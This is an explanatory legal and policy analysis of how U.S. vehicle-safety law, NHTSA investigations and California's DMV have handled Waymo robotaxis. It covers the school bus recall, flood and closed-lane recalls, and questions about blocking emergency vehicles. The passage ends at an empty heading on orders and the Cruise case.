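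Whether driving into a closed lane counts as a safety defect depends more on the facts. Cones may protect workers, an open trench or wet paint, and only the wet paint poses no serious danger. NHTSA would need to show that the cars enter closed lanes often enough and that some of those lanes have people or holes in them, which is plainly true of roadworks in general. It would not need a collision at any particular site. It would be harder to decide which entries were mistakes, because a worker with a flag may wave traffic into a coned-off lane, but video should settle most of those disputes.

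In 2026, Waymo also chose to issue a recall involving construction zones. These recalls show that NHTSA's theory works in practice, but they set no precedent. In the X-car case, GM had already recalled some of the cars twice, and the D.C. Circuit treated both recalls as voluntary, not as proof of a defect.

### Blocking an ambulance

Blocking an ambulance is harder to classify as a safety defect because both parts of the Act's definition of safety refer to accidents. The Act's stated purpose, in section 30101 of the U.S. Code, is also to reduce "traffic accidents and deaths and injuries resulting from traffic accidents". If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance and a patient dies of a heart attack, the car's performance has contributed to the death, but no traffic accident has occurred.

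NHTSA would surely begin with blockages that create a risk of collision. An ambulance may cross into oncoming traffic to get past, or another driver may run into the stopped robotaxi. The 2016 bulletin lists stalling, along with fire, as a substantial hazard that can matter even if it is rare. A robotaxi that drives into a fire scene can also hit a firefighter. On facts like these, blocking an ambulance becomes an ordinary defect case, though NHTSA would have to persuade a judge that such collisions are likely enough to matter. The known blockages in San Francisco, Austin and Dallas do not seem to have caused any such collisions.

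If delay is the only harm, NHTSA's best argument starts from the Act's protection of "the public", which includes people outside the car. Section 30102 does not define "accident", and judges have already looked beyond collisions. In the carburettor case, the D.C. Circuit readily called engine fires a safety risk even though they started without a collision. An unintended stop that leads to someone's death could be an accident in the same loose sense. The argument is stronger when the delayed ambulance is on its way to a crash, because the delay then makes a death resulting from a traffic accident more likely. Judges have also repeatedly read the Act as preventive and refused to confine it to the narrow categories that manufacturers proposed.

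A developer would answer that Congress used "accident" or "accidents" four times in these two provisions and presumably chose the word deliberately. A burning engine endangers people in or near the vehicle, whereas a blocked ambulance leaves a patient in danger from an illness the car did not cause. If delaying an ambulance is enough for a safety defect, a car that breaks down in a tunnel and holds one up has a safety defect too, and it is hard to see where the category ends. NHTSA's own bulletin lists the severity of the hazard "to the vehicle and occupant" among the factors the agency weighs, and does not mention people elsewhere. The states already punish drivers who obstruct emergency vehicles. A developer might add that the bill now before Congress on emergency response would be less necessary if the 1966 Act already covered the problem, though judges give little weight to bills that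 have not passed.

The developer's reading of the text is stronger when delay is the only harm. No court appears to have ruled on this, and NHTSA does not appear to have obtained a recall for delay alone. Doubt about the law might explain why Morrison called the problem a danger to the public in his letter but never a defect, although he may simply have wanted to try persuasion before investigating.

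NHTSA can probably avoid deciding whether blocking the road is itself a safety defect by focusing on the cause. A car whose software cannot recognise a closed emergency scene or follow an officer's signals will sometimes stop in the way and sometimes drive towards people. The risk of hitting someone would justify a recall, and the same software update might well reduce the blockages. This approach would not cover a car that recognises the scene correctly, stops well clear of everyone and then waits ten minutes for remote assistance in the only lane an ambulance can use.

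### The Tesla Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes had injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares or cones. Five years later, Morrison said driverless cars were missing much the same signals.

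NHTSA concluded from the investigation that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers watching the road, so they failed to step in when the system was about to hit something. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA had warned that a semi-autonomous system might pose an unreasonable risk if it did not allow for an inattentive driver having to retake control. The principle that a manufacturer has to plan for foreseeable misuse goes back to the case of GM's overloaded trucks.

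Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with stronger warnings. Cars with the update continued to crash, so in April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall was adequate.

NHTSA can't use its Autopilot theory against a robotaxi, because the theory depended on drivers' attention wandering and a robotaxi has no driver. The Autopilot case began with a death and 17 injuries, and NHTSA still took 28 months to get a recall. An investigation into robotaxis blocking ambulances would begin with complaints from fire chiefs and no proven casualties, and NHTSA would have to establish a more doubtful point of law. A company can shorten the process by agreeing to a recall, as Waymo did over school buses, but NHTSA has less leverage when its legal case is weak.

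### Whether a low crash rate is a defence

Waymo could answer any of these allegations by citing its 82% reduction in injury crashes. GM made a similar defence in the X-car case, with figures showing that X-cars had fewer accidents than various competing models. NHTSA accepted the figures but argued that they proved little. Driver error causes most accidents, so a rare brake fault would barely affect the total. A fleet's failures at emergency scenes can likewise have little effect on its crash rate.

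GM's defence succeeded at trial in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), where Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that even if the brakes were defective, the risk was not unreasonable. The D.C. Circuit upheld the result on the narrower ground that NHTSA had not proved a defect. In a footnote, it called NHTSA's objections to accident statistics "substantial arguments which we leave to another day". No appeals court seems to have returned to them in the 38 years since.

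Jackson's reasoning would be of limited help to a robotaxi company. He found that X-cars were no more likely than other cars to be in a skidding accident, the kind the alleged defect would cause. To make the same argument, Waymo would need separate figures for school buses, roadworks and emergency scenes, and a fair comparison for each. Nobody has published such figures for emergency scenes. It is also unclear what the comparison should be. In the GM cases, judges compared vehicles and parts with other vehicles and parts. A human driver is neither, so a court might prefer to compare one automated system with another.

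The pitman arm decision is a bigger obstacle, because GM lost even though those Cadillacs had gone 24 billion miles without a documented injury from the defect. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are about 1% of that distance. The Act also doesn't provide for weighing a defect against a vehicle's other merits. A car with excellent brakes still needs a recall if its airbags don't work. A low overall crash rate is therefore unlikely to defeat a well-supported finding about one fault, although the question isn't formally settled.

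Crash rates could matter more in deciding what is reasonable. In 1975, the D.C. Circuit interpreted "unreasonable" as requiring a common-sense balance between safety and cost. Jackson also considered whether fixing one danger would create another, and thought that brakes less prone to lock the rear wheels would make the front wheels skid sooner. A developer could similarly argue that teaching its cars to move out of an ambulance's path more boldly would cause more collisions, and that parking the fleet would send passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often.

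That last argument is Waymo's best use of its safety record, but it bears more on the remedy than on whether a defect exists. If a software update corrects the behaviour while the cars keep running, the public keeps the benefit of the low crash rate. The remedy conflicts with that benefit only when the company has no fix ready and has to keep its cars off some roads until it does.

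## The Waymo school bus investigation and recall

Waymo voluntarily filed a recall in December 2025, less than eight weeks after NHTSA began investigating why Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. The cars kept passing school buses after the software update meant to prevent this. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation to find out whether the update had worked.

### The Atlanta video

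On September 22, 2025, a school bus stopped in Atlanta to let children off. Its red lights were flashing, its stop arm was extended on the left, and its crossing control arm was extended at the front. The crossing control arm is a long bar that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them.

A driverless Waymo car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front and drove away down the other side. It passed both of the bus's arms, the first while children were getting off nearby, according to the NHTSA document that opened the investigation. WXIA, a local television station, broadcast a video of the incident (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*).

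ODI opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on October 17, based on a single incident that it had learned about from the news and that involved no crash. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week. Given that distance and its contacts with Waymo, ODI thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. They had, but NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have revealed them.

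A preliminary evaluation is mainly for gathering facts. ODI describes the problem, estimates how many vehicles could have it (2,000 for Waymo, which turned out to be too low) and sends the manufacturer questions. It can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, in which its staff study the cause in more depth and may test vehicles themselves. If they find a defect, ODI normally asks the manufacturer for a recall before NHTSA starts the formal process for ordering one. A manufacturer can file a recall at any point, and Waymo filed one before its first set of answers was due.

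### Austin's request and ODI's email

The Austin Independent School District's buses have cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop arm is out. By late November 2025, the district had documented 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, according to Good Morning America. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more illegal passings.

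The Austin district wrote to Waymo asking it to stop running its cars when children usually travel to and from school. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* dates the letter to November 20. The district complained that five of the incidents had happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software.

Waymo installed the update in stages between November 5 and November 17, which weakens those five incidents as evidence against it. A car that passed a bus during that period may still have been running the old software. The district wrote only three days after the last car received the update.

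Tanya Topka, who directs ODI, sent Waymo a follow-up email on November 24. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether the company had stopped service during school hours or planned to, and whether it had developed a suitable software fix. She then asked, "does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?"

The email cited no legal authority, set no deadline and did not say that the cars had a defect. But Waymo would have had difficulty answering no to the last question, because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA even if it has already repaired every vehicle. To justify not filing one, Waymo would have had to explain to the head of ODI why driving past children getting off a bus was not dangerous.

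### The formal request for information

Nine days later, ODI sent Waymo twelve requests under its statutory power to investigate, with replies due by January 20, 2026. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the office warned that Waymo could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond fully, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

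ODI asked about any case in which a Waymo car had allegedly passed a school bus with its stop arm out, as well as cases in which the bus was only preparing to load or just finishing. For each case, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. It also requested a reconstruction showing the software's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. An investigator could use this material to see whether the car had failed to recognise the bus or had recognised it and driven on anyway.

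Two of the other requests proved important later. One was for information on what part remote assistants played and how they or the software determined that a car could pass a stopped bus. The other was for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

ODI also asked about every relevant software change since March 2020 and any that Waymo might make in the next 120 days. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

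### How the software went wrong

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed on December 10 to start the recall. Its cars have a feature meant to keep them from delaying what the company calls priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, for example by moving out of a bus's way.

According to Waymo, this feature first caused its cars to pass stopped school buses after a software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. A car would correctly slow or stop for a school bus, but the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Because the software ranked clearing the way above waiting, the car then drove on while the bus's lights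 were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The problem came from combining the feature that makes room for buses with the new prediction method, without a rule that waiting for children matters more than keeping a bus moving. No part had broken. The feature is useful, and the prediction method presumably improved the driving in other situations. Under ISO 21448, this looks like an insufficiency of specification. Waymo's update added the missing rule, so that a car would prioritize staying still for a school bus with its signals on over getting out of the way, and made other improvements around school buses.

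The fault is relevant to Morrison's later demand that driverless cars get out of the way of emergency crews, because a car that moves more readily will sometimes move when it should have stayed still.

It is unclear whether this fault caused the Atlanta incident. The first event that Waymo attributed to the fault also happened on September 22, but Waymo did not say where. Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph before proceeding, while ODI described one that stopped. Waymo also said it found its case through its own monitoring. Both may have described the same event. If not, the incident that started the investigation may have had a different cause.

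### A recall of cars that already had the update

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while looking into a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On October 30, an internal committee decided to send out the correction without waiting for the next regular software release. All 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17, more than three weeks before Waymo filed the recall.

On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board, a more senior internal body, decided to recall the software after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The form gives neither the human rate nor Waymo's own, so outsiders cannot tell how the two compared or how much the comparison influenced the decision. When Waymo announced the recall on December 5, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo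 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, also said in the announcement that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Readers can learn almost nothing from that figure about how the cars behave around school buses, and Peña did not treat it as a reason to avoid a recall. Waymo said in the same statement that high safety standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (quoted in Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

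Waymo was more guarded in the recall form. It accepted that driving past a stopped school bus could increase the risk of a collision compared with staying still, but said that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians had worked throughout. It reported 12 citations for this behaviour, all between September 25 and November 14. That is fewer than Austin's 19 incidents, partly because not every incident leads to a citation and partly because Waymo left out citations it attributed to other causes.

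The recall required almost no further work. Waymo owned every affected car, so it had no customers to notify and no repairs to schedule. The recall did not take the cars off the road. They had already received the update, and Waymo refused to suspend service around Austin's schools. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) mistakenly reported that the recall had removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road.

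The recall made the cause public and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. If Waymo had updated its software without a recall, parents and school officials might never have learned why the cars were driving off.

### How much the pressure achieved

Waymo called the recall voluntary, and NHTSA had not ordered it, but it came after considerable pressure. The timing suggests that Topka's email mattered more than the formal request. By Waymo's chronology, the company decided on the recall eight days after the email and one day before ODI sent the twelve requests. This does not prove that the email caused the decision, because Waymo may have known that a formal request was coming or may already have been considering a recall.

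It is harder to credit NHTSA with the software update. Thirteen days after ODI opened the investigation, Waymo decided to speed up the update, but its engineers had also noticed the problem in their own data. Waymo monitors its cars closely enough that it might have acted as quickly without a federal investigation.

The recall came 54 days after PE25013 opened, compared with 28 months in the Tesla Autopilot case. It was probably faster largely because Waymo had already installed the update, so filing a form did the company little harm beyond some bad publicity. Suspending service during school hours would have meant losing rides every weekday, and Waymo declined. Topka had asked about the suspension, but her office did not demand one in the information request. Informal pressure therefore got Austin an explanation and a public record, but not the suspension the district wanted while it waited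 to see whether the update worked.

### More violations in Austin

Austin's count of violations had risen to 20 by early January 2026, according to Campus Safety, and to 23 later that month. District spokesperson JJ Maldonado told Education Week that the violations had continued after the December recall, and the district renewed its appeal to Waymo. Atlanta's schools had also asked the company not to offer rides when pupils were arriving or leaving.

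These later incidents are better evidence of whether the update worked than the five in November, because every affected car had the update by then. They still do not show that it failed to correct the fault described in the recall form, since a car can pass a school bus for other reasons. The best-documented case, on January 12, seems to have had a different cause.

On January 23, NTSB, the federal accident investigator, opened an investigation (HWY26FH007) into the Austin incidents. In March, it published a preliminary account of the January 12 incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

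At about 7:55 am, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

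The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car stopped correctly, then moved off after a human assistant wrongly indicated that the bus's signals were off, so the fault that Waymo had recalled does not explain this incident. An update that prioritizes waiting for a school bus over clearing the way cannot help when the car has been told that the signals are off. NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant could see, or why the software needed a person's answer about a bus with flashing lights and two stop arms out.

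Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point about human drivers and makes it believable that Waymo's cars pass school buses less often than people do. But this was only one stop, and NTSB chose it because a Waymo car had done something wrong there, so it cannot show how the rates compare. Unlike one driver's mistake, a badly designed question to remote staff could also cause trouble wherever Waymo operates.

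NTSB is also examining the other Austin incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. The board cannot order a recall, but it intends to issue safety recommendations after it determines the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

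### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, about three-quarters of the company's fleet, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

In the opening document, NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and that "a majority" happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the document, notes that NHTSA treated the total as confidential. The only count NHTSA published was of eight traffic citations from the Austin district. The other incidents may be ones that Waymo itself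 reported, since NHTSA also withheld the manufacturer's count.

In the query, ODI will assess whether Waymo's update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. ODI can close the query if the update was adequate, or press for a new or wider recall if it was not. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found the update inadequate.

NHTSA did not open the query until almost eleven months after the recall, although Austin had been reporting violations by updated cars since the winter. The preliminary evaluation stayed open, so ODI could keep collecting evidence. But the public had no official indication that the problem had continued after the update until most of another school year had passed and a new one had begun.

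Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. If true, this is encouraging, because Austin had shown that it was watching closely and its buses carry cameras. But the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and Waymo has expanded into several new cities, where the buses may not have cameras. Violations can also go uncited. The first event that Waymo traced to the recalled fault produced no citation, and the company found it only in its own data.

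### Testing whether the update worked

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update doesn't show whether they became less frequent, because it is based on a count rather than a rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars illegally passed ten buses a month in the two months before the update and three a month in the nine school months after it. The monthly number would have fallen by 70%, yet most of the incidents, 27 of 47, would have come after the update.

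The same statement could fit an update that did very little. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If NHTSA's count ends early in 2026, the cars passed more buses in a similar period after the update than before it. NHTSA has not published the dates, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is closer to the truth.

ODI can probably measure improvement better, because it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters, before and after the update, would show whether the cars had improved even as the fleet grew. The number of encounters would also show how strong the evidence from a clean record is. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to handle about 5,700 stopped buses in a row without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that they fail less than once in 1,900 encounters. The D.C. Circuit considered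 that failure rate clearly significant for GM wheels in 1975.

The result will also depend on what ODI thinks Waymo promised to fix. In the recall form, Waymo described one fault, in which a car moves off because its software calculates that it is blocking a priority vehicle. The update may have removed that fault completely, in which case Waymo could argue that the recall succeeded and that incidents like the one on January 12 are a separate matter. But a child stepping out from behind a bus is in the same danger whether the car moved because of a bad prediction or a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan. ODI was already asking about the behaviour as a whole in December 2025, including the role of remote assistants, so it has grounds to want a broader remedy.

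A software remedy is also less permanent than a mechanical one. A new brake hose stays in the car, but Waymo regularly replaces its driving software. A routine release in August 2025 made its cars start driving past stopped school buses, and a later release could do so again. A successful test of the November 2025 update would therefore not show that the cars now on the road are safe around school buses. Waymo would have to repeat the test whenever it changed how its cars predict or respond to other road users.

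## Recalls over flooded roads and construction zones

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026 over how its cars drive. One concerned flooded roads, two concerned closed freeway lanes, and one concerned officers directing traffic by hand. In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo kept its cars away from the danger before it had a software fix, which an ordinary carmaker cannot do with cars it has sold. In November, California stopped relying on Waymo's own limits and banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

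### The flooded road

On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on. This is the only incident Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to Waymo, the fault is that the systems slow but do not stop for such water on faster roads, so a car could lose control.

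The sensors had worked, so the weakness was in the software's response, which Waymo does not explain. The response may have been a compromise, because other drivers can hit a car that stops in a 40 mph lane, and sensors that detect the water's surface cannot easily measure its depth. Driving slowly through a wide puddle is reasonable, but the software needed a stricter rule for water it had already flagged as possibly impassable.

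Traffic Technology Today reported that people had to pull another empty Waymo car out of a flood earlier, on April 4. Waymo's chronology omits that incident, possibly because the recall covers only faster roads.

Waymo restricted its service that same day, April 20. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board, which had also approved the school bus recall, decided on a recall. In its acknowledgement letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA dated Waymo's report to May 1 and described the restrictions as an interim remedy. Under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied", NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy, but set no deadline.

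Waymo said it was developing a final remedy, but it does not appear to have filed one by early December, more than seven months after the incident. Unless the company has changed the software without amending the form, a car that comes to a flood on a fast road may still drive into it. The restrictions make that less likely, but they rely on forecasts and maps, which can miss floods caused by problems such as blocked drains.

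### Closed ramps in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Also on April 20, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, a less senior internal body, began reviewing six cases in which Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. One happened on April 11 and five on April 19. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of freeway closures.

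Despite those measures, on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached merging lanes, according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8. NHTSA dates Waymo's report to June 12. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo left out its other systems because they could not yet drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

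Waymo gives two causes, which could act separately or together. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard, which the form does not identify.

Driving software commonly works out several possible paths, gives each a penalty score and takes the path with the lowest score. For example, if passing close to a braking lorry scored 80 and driving between two cones scored 50, the car would drive between the cones, even though there might be workers behind them. Raising the score for the cones to 200 would reverse the choice. But the higher score would apply only if the software had recognised that the cones closed the lane, so a fix would also have to improve recognition.

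In ISO 21448's terms, the poor ranking looks like an insufficiency of specification, and the failure to recognise the construction zone looks like a performance insufficiency. The ranking fault also resembles the one behind the school bus recall, in which the software prioritised clearing the way for a bus over waiting for children.

The Phoenix incidents should have been easier to prevent because the closures were planned, and Waymo could in principle have marked them on the cars' maps beforehand. A car that meets an unexpected line of cones has to interpret it while driving at freeway speed.

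### The June software update

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and began returning its cars to freeways on June 25. By June 29, every car capable of driverless operation had the update, according to the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* of July 2. The cars that returned to freeways in the first few days presumably all had it, though the form does not include this detail.

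The update improves how the cars recognise freeway construction zones and gives those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows a car down when the software detects that the car may already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered one.

The same software also improves how the cars respond to emergency vehicles. Waymo reported this six days before Morrison sent his letter about interference with first responders, so it was already working on part of the problem. But the improvement applies only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it would not change how the car responds to a fire engine on an ordinary city street. It also might not help if the car fails to detect the cones. Waymo does not describe what the cars now do differently.

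### Closed lanes again in the autumn

The cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by October. Waymo's later recall documents list eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, so they did not affect its crash rate.

Waymo had listed 13 incidents in the spring, but comparing them with the 11 in the autumn does not show whether the June update helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly in either period. The reason the new list starts on October 1 is also unclear. If there were no incidents between July and September, a later software release or a busier season of roadworks may have undone some of the improvement. Waymo may also simply have started its review from that date.

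On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. This incident drew the most official attention. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them, often so crews can deal with something on the road ahead.

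According to Rivers, the Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that way too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. A traffic break has no cones and may have no visible cause, so a driver has to recognize it from the patrol cars' movements and lights. Waymo's June improvement for emergency vehicles may not have applied, because the car was not reported to be in a construction zone.

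### California's freeway ban

On November 11, California's DMV restricted both the permit under which Waymo carries passengers and the one under which it tests driverless cars, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The freeway ban became public on November 17. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. He said similar incidents had occurred on May 18, the Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

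*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV thought the hazard remained despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with eleven entries into closed lanes in less than six weeks, although these may be a tiny share of the closures Waymo's cars passed. The DMV's concern about workers also doesn't depend on a collision having happened.

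Inside Global Tech notes that under the regulations California adopted in April, an "imminent hazard" is also a ground for revoking a permit. The DMV chose a narrower type of measure, one it could not have imposed on Cruise in 2023, and Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

The ban applies only in California, where Waymo offered driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Waymo also suspended these rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other places it offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

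### The two recalls of November 19

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA eight days after the ban took effect. One concerned officers directing traffic at intersections, and Waymo had already finished the software update for it. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

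Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped when police order it, so the software probably dropped the order once it no longer detected the officer. A human driver would assume the order still stood. Waymo completed the update on November 6. An Austin police lieutenant had told the city council in April that the cars had trouble following officers' directions, so the broader problem had been public for more than six months, though perhaps not this fault.

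The other recall, 26E086, addresses cars entering a closed freeway lane and continuing to drive in it. It applies to 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. As of November 30, Waymo had no permanent fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have announced a date for driverless freeway rides to resume, so the cars remain off freeways in early December.

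The software fix from the June recall reached every affected car, yet Waymo had to recall the fleet for much the same behaviour five months later. The new recall includes sixth-generation cars, so some of the autumn incidents may have involved cars outside the June recall. Even so, the DMV had reason to doubt that another update would be enough without evidence that it worked.

### Why a recall does not take the cars off the road

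In a letter to Waymo about an earlier recall, NHTSA explained that once a manufacturer has reported a safety defect, it may not sell an affected vehicle or introduce it into interstate commerce until it has remedied the defect. A recall does not in itself forbid anyone to drive a vehicle before the manufacturer has fixed it, so it does not stop Waymo from running robotaxis already in its fleet.

Cars that join the fleet during an open recall are a harder case. Waymo's flood recall covered 3,791 driving systems in the spring, and its closed-lane recall covered 4,488 in November, so the company seems to have added several hundred cars while the flooding fault still had no final remedy. Waymo wrote in the flood recall form that newly produced cars would operate within its latest limits. It is doubtful that such limits satisfy the rule, because NHTSA had marked the remedy as not supplied, but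 the agency does not appear to have objected.

Because Waymo owns every car, it does not depend on customers to respond to a recall notice or visit a dealer. It knows which software each car is running, and in June it updated all 3,871 cars in 13 days. It can also change where or when the cars drive as part of the remedy. A conventional carmaker can only advise customers to avoid flooded roads.

Waymo's ownership of its fleet also has drawbacks for the public. Waymo has no outside owners to notify, and the recall rules do not require it to notify passengers. Anyone who took a freeway ride in Phoenix in late April had no recall notice to consult about the cars that had driven past ramp closure signs. Waymo also has to judge whether its fleet is defective while earning fares from it, so taking cars off a profitable route costs it money immediately. A carmaker has to pay for recall repairs,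 but it has already been paid for the cars.

After a recall, NHTSA requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. These are useful when thousands of owners have yet to bring in their cars. For a fleet that receives an update within two weeks, the number of updated cars soon stops being informative. As with the school buses, NHTSA would learn more from the share of encounters with flooded roads or construction zones that the cars mishandled after the update.

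### Operating limits, recalls and state restrictions

The freeway incidents allow a fairly direct comparison of what Waymo, NHTSA's recall system and California each did:

| | Waymo's freeway restrictions in May | Federal recall 26E035 | California's freeway ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest trigger | Seven cars in closed lanes on May 18 | The same incidents | A construction closure on November 5 and the highway patrol incident on November 6 |
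| Time from trigger | 1 day | 25 days to Waymo's report, 42 days until every car had the update | 6 days from the construction closure |
| Effect on freeway driving | Restricts it | None until the software changes | Stops driverless operation |
| Where it applies | Wherever Waymo chooses | Nationwide | California |
| Who can end it | Waymo | Waymo, by remedying the defect | The DMV |

Waymo's own limits took effect fastest, and keeping a car off freeways prevents it from entering closed freeway lanes. Their weakness is that Waymo also decides when to lift them. It let its cars return to freeways on June 25, relying on its own update, and by October they were entering closed lanes again.

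The federal recall was much slower, partly because a manufacturer has no legal duty to file one until it decides that it has a safety defect. Waymo's Safety Board took four days to reach that decision about floods, after one listed incident. For construction zones, it took seven weeks from the committee's first review. Waymo may have believed in April that better information about closures would solve the Phoenix problem, but the difference shows how much the timing depends on the company. Waymo's chronologies for both recalls list only internal meetings, not any NHTSA investigation.

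Like the school bus recall, these recalls still gave the public an explanation and NHTSA a remedy to check, which Waymo's limits alone did not. Recall 26E086 may also make it harder for Waymo to quietly end its current freeway pause. If Waymo resumed driverless freeway rides without a permanent fix, it would be abandoning the interim remedy for a defect it had already admitted.

California acted quickly and imposed a ban that Waymo cannot lift itself. The six-day figure slightly overstates the DMV's speed, though. Groveman cited the May 18 incidents as part of the same problem, so the state had seen the pattern begin almost six months before it imposed the ban.

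Before the DMV reopens the freeways to Waymo, the company must show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. This requirement covers the highway patrol incident, which neither of the November recalls clearly covers. The DMV does not appear to have published a required success rate, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether Waymo has met the condition.

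That test applies only to California's freeways. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Waymo can end its pause once it has fixed the defect it reported to NHTSA and considers the cars ready.

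## Orders, penalties and the Cruise case

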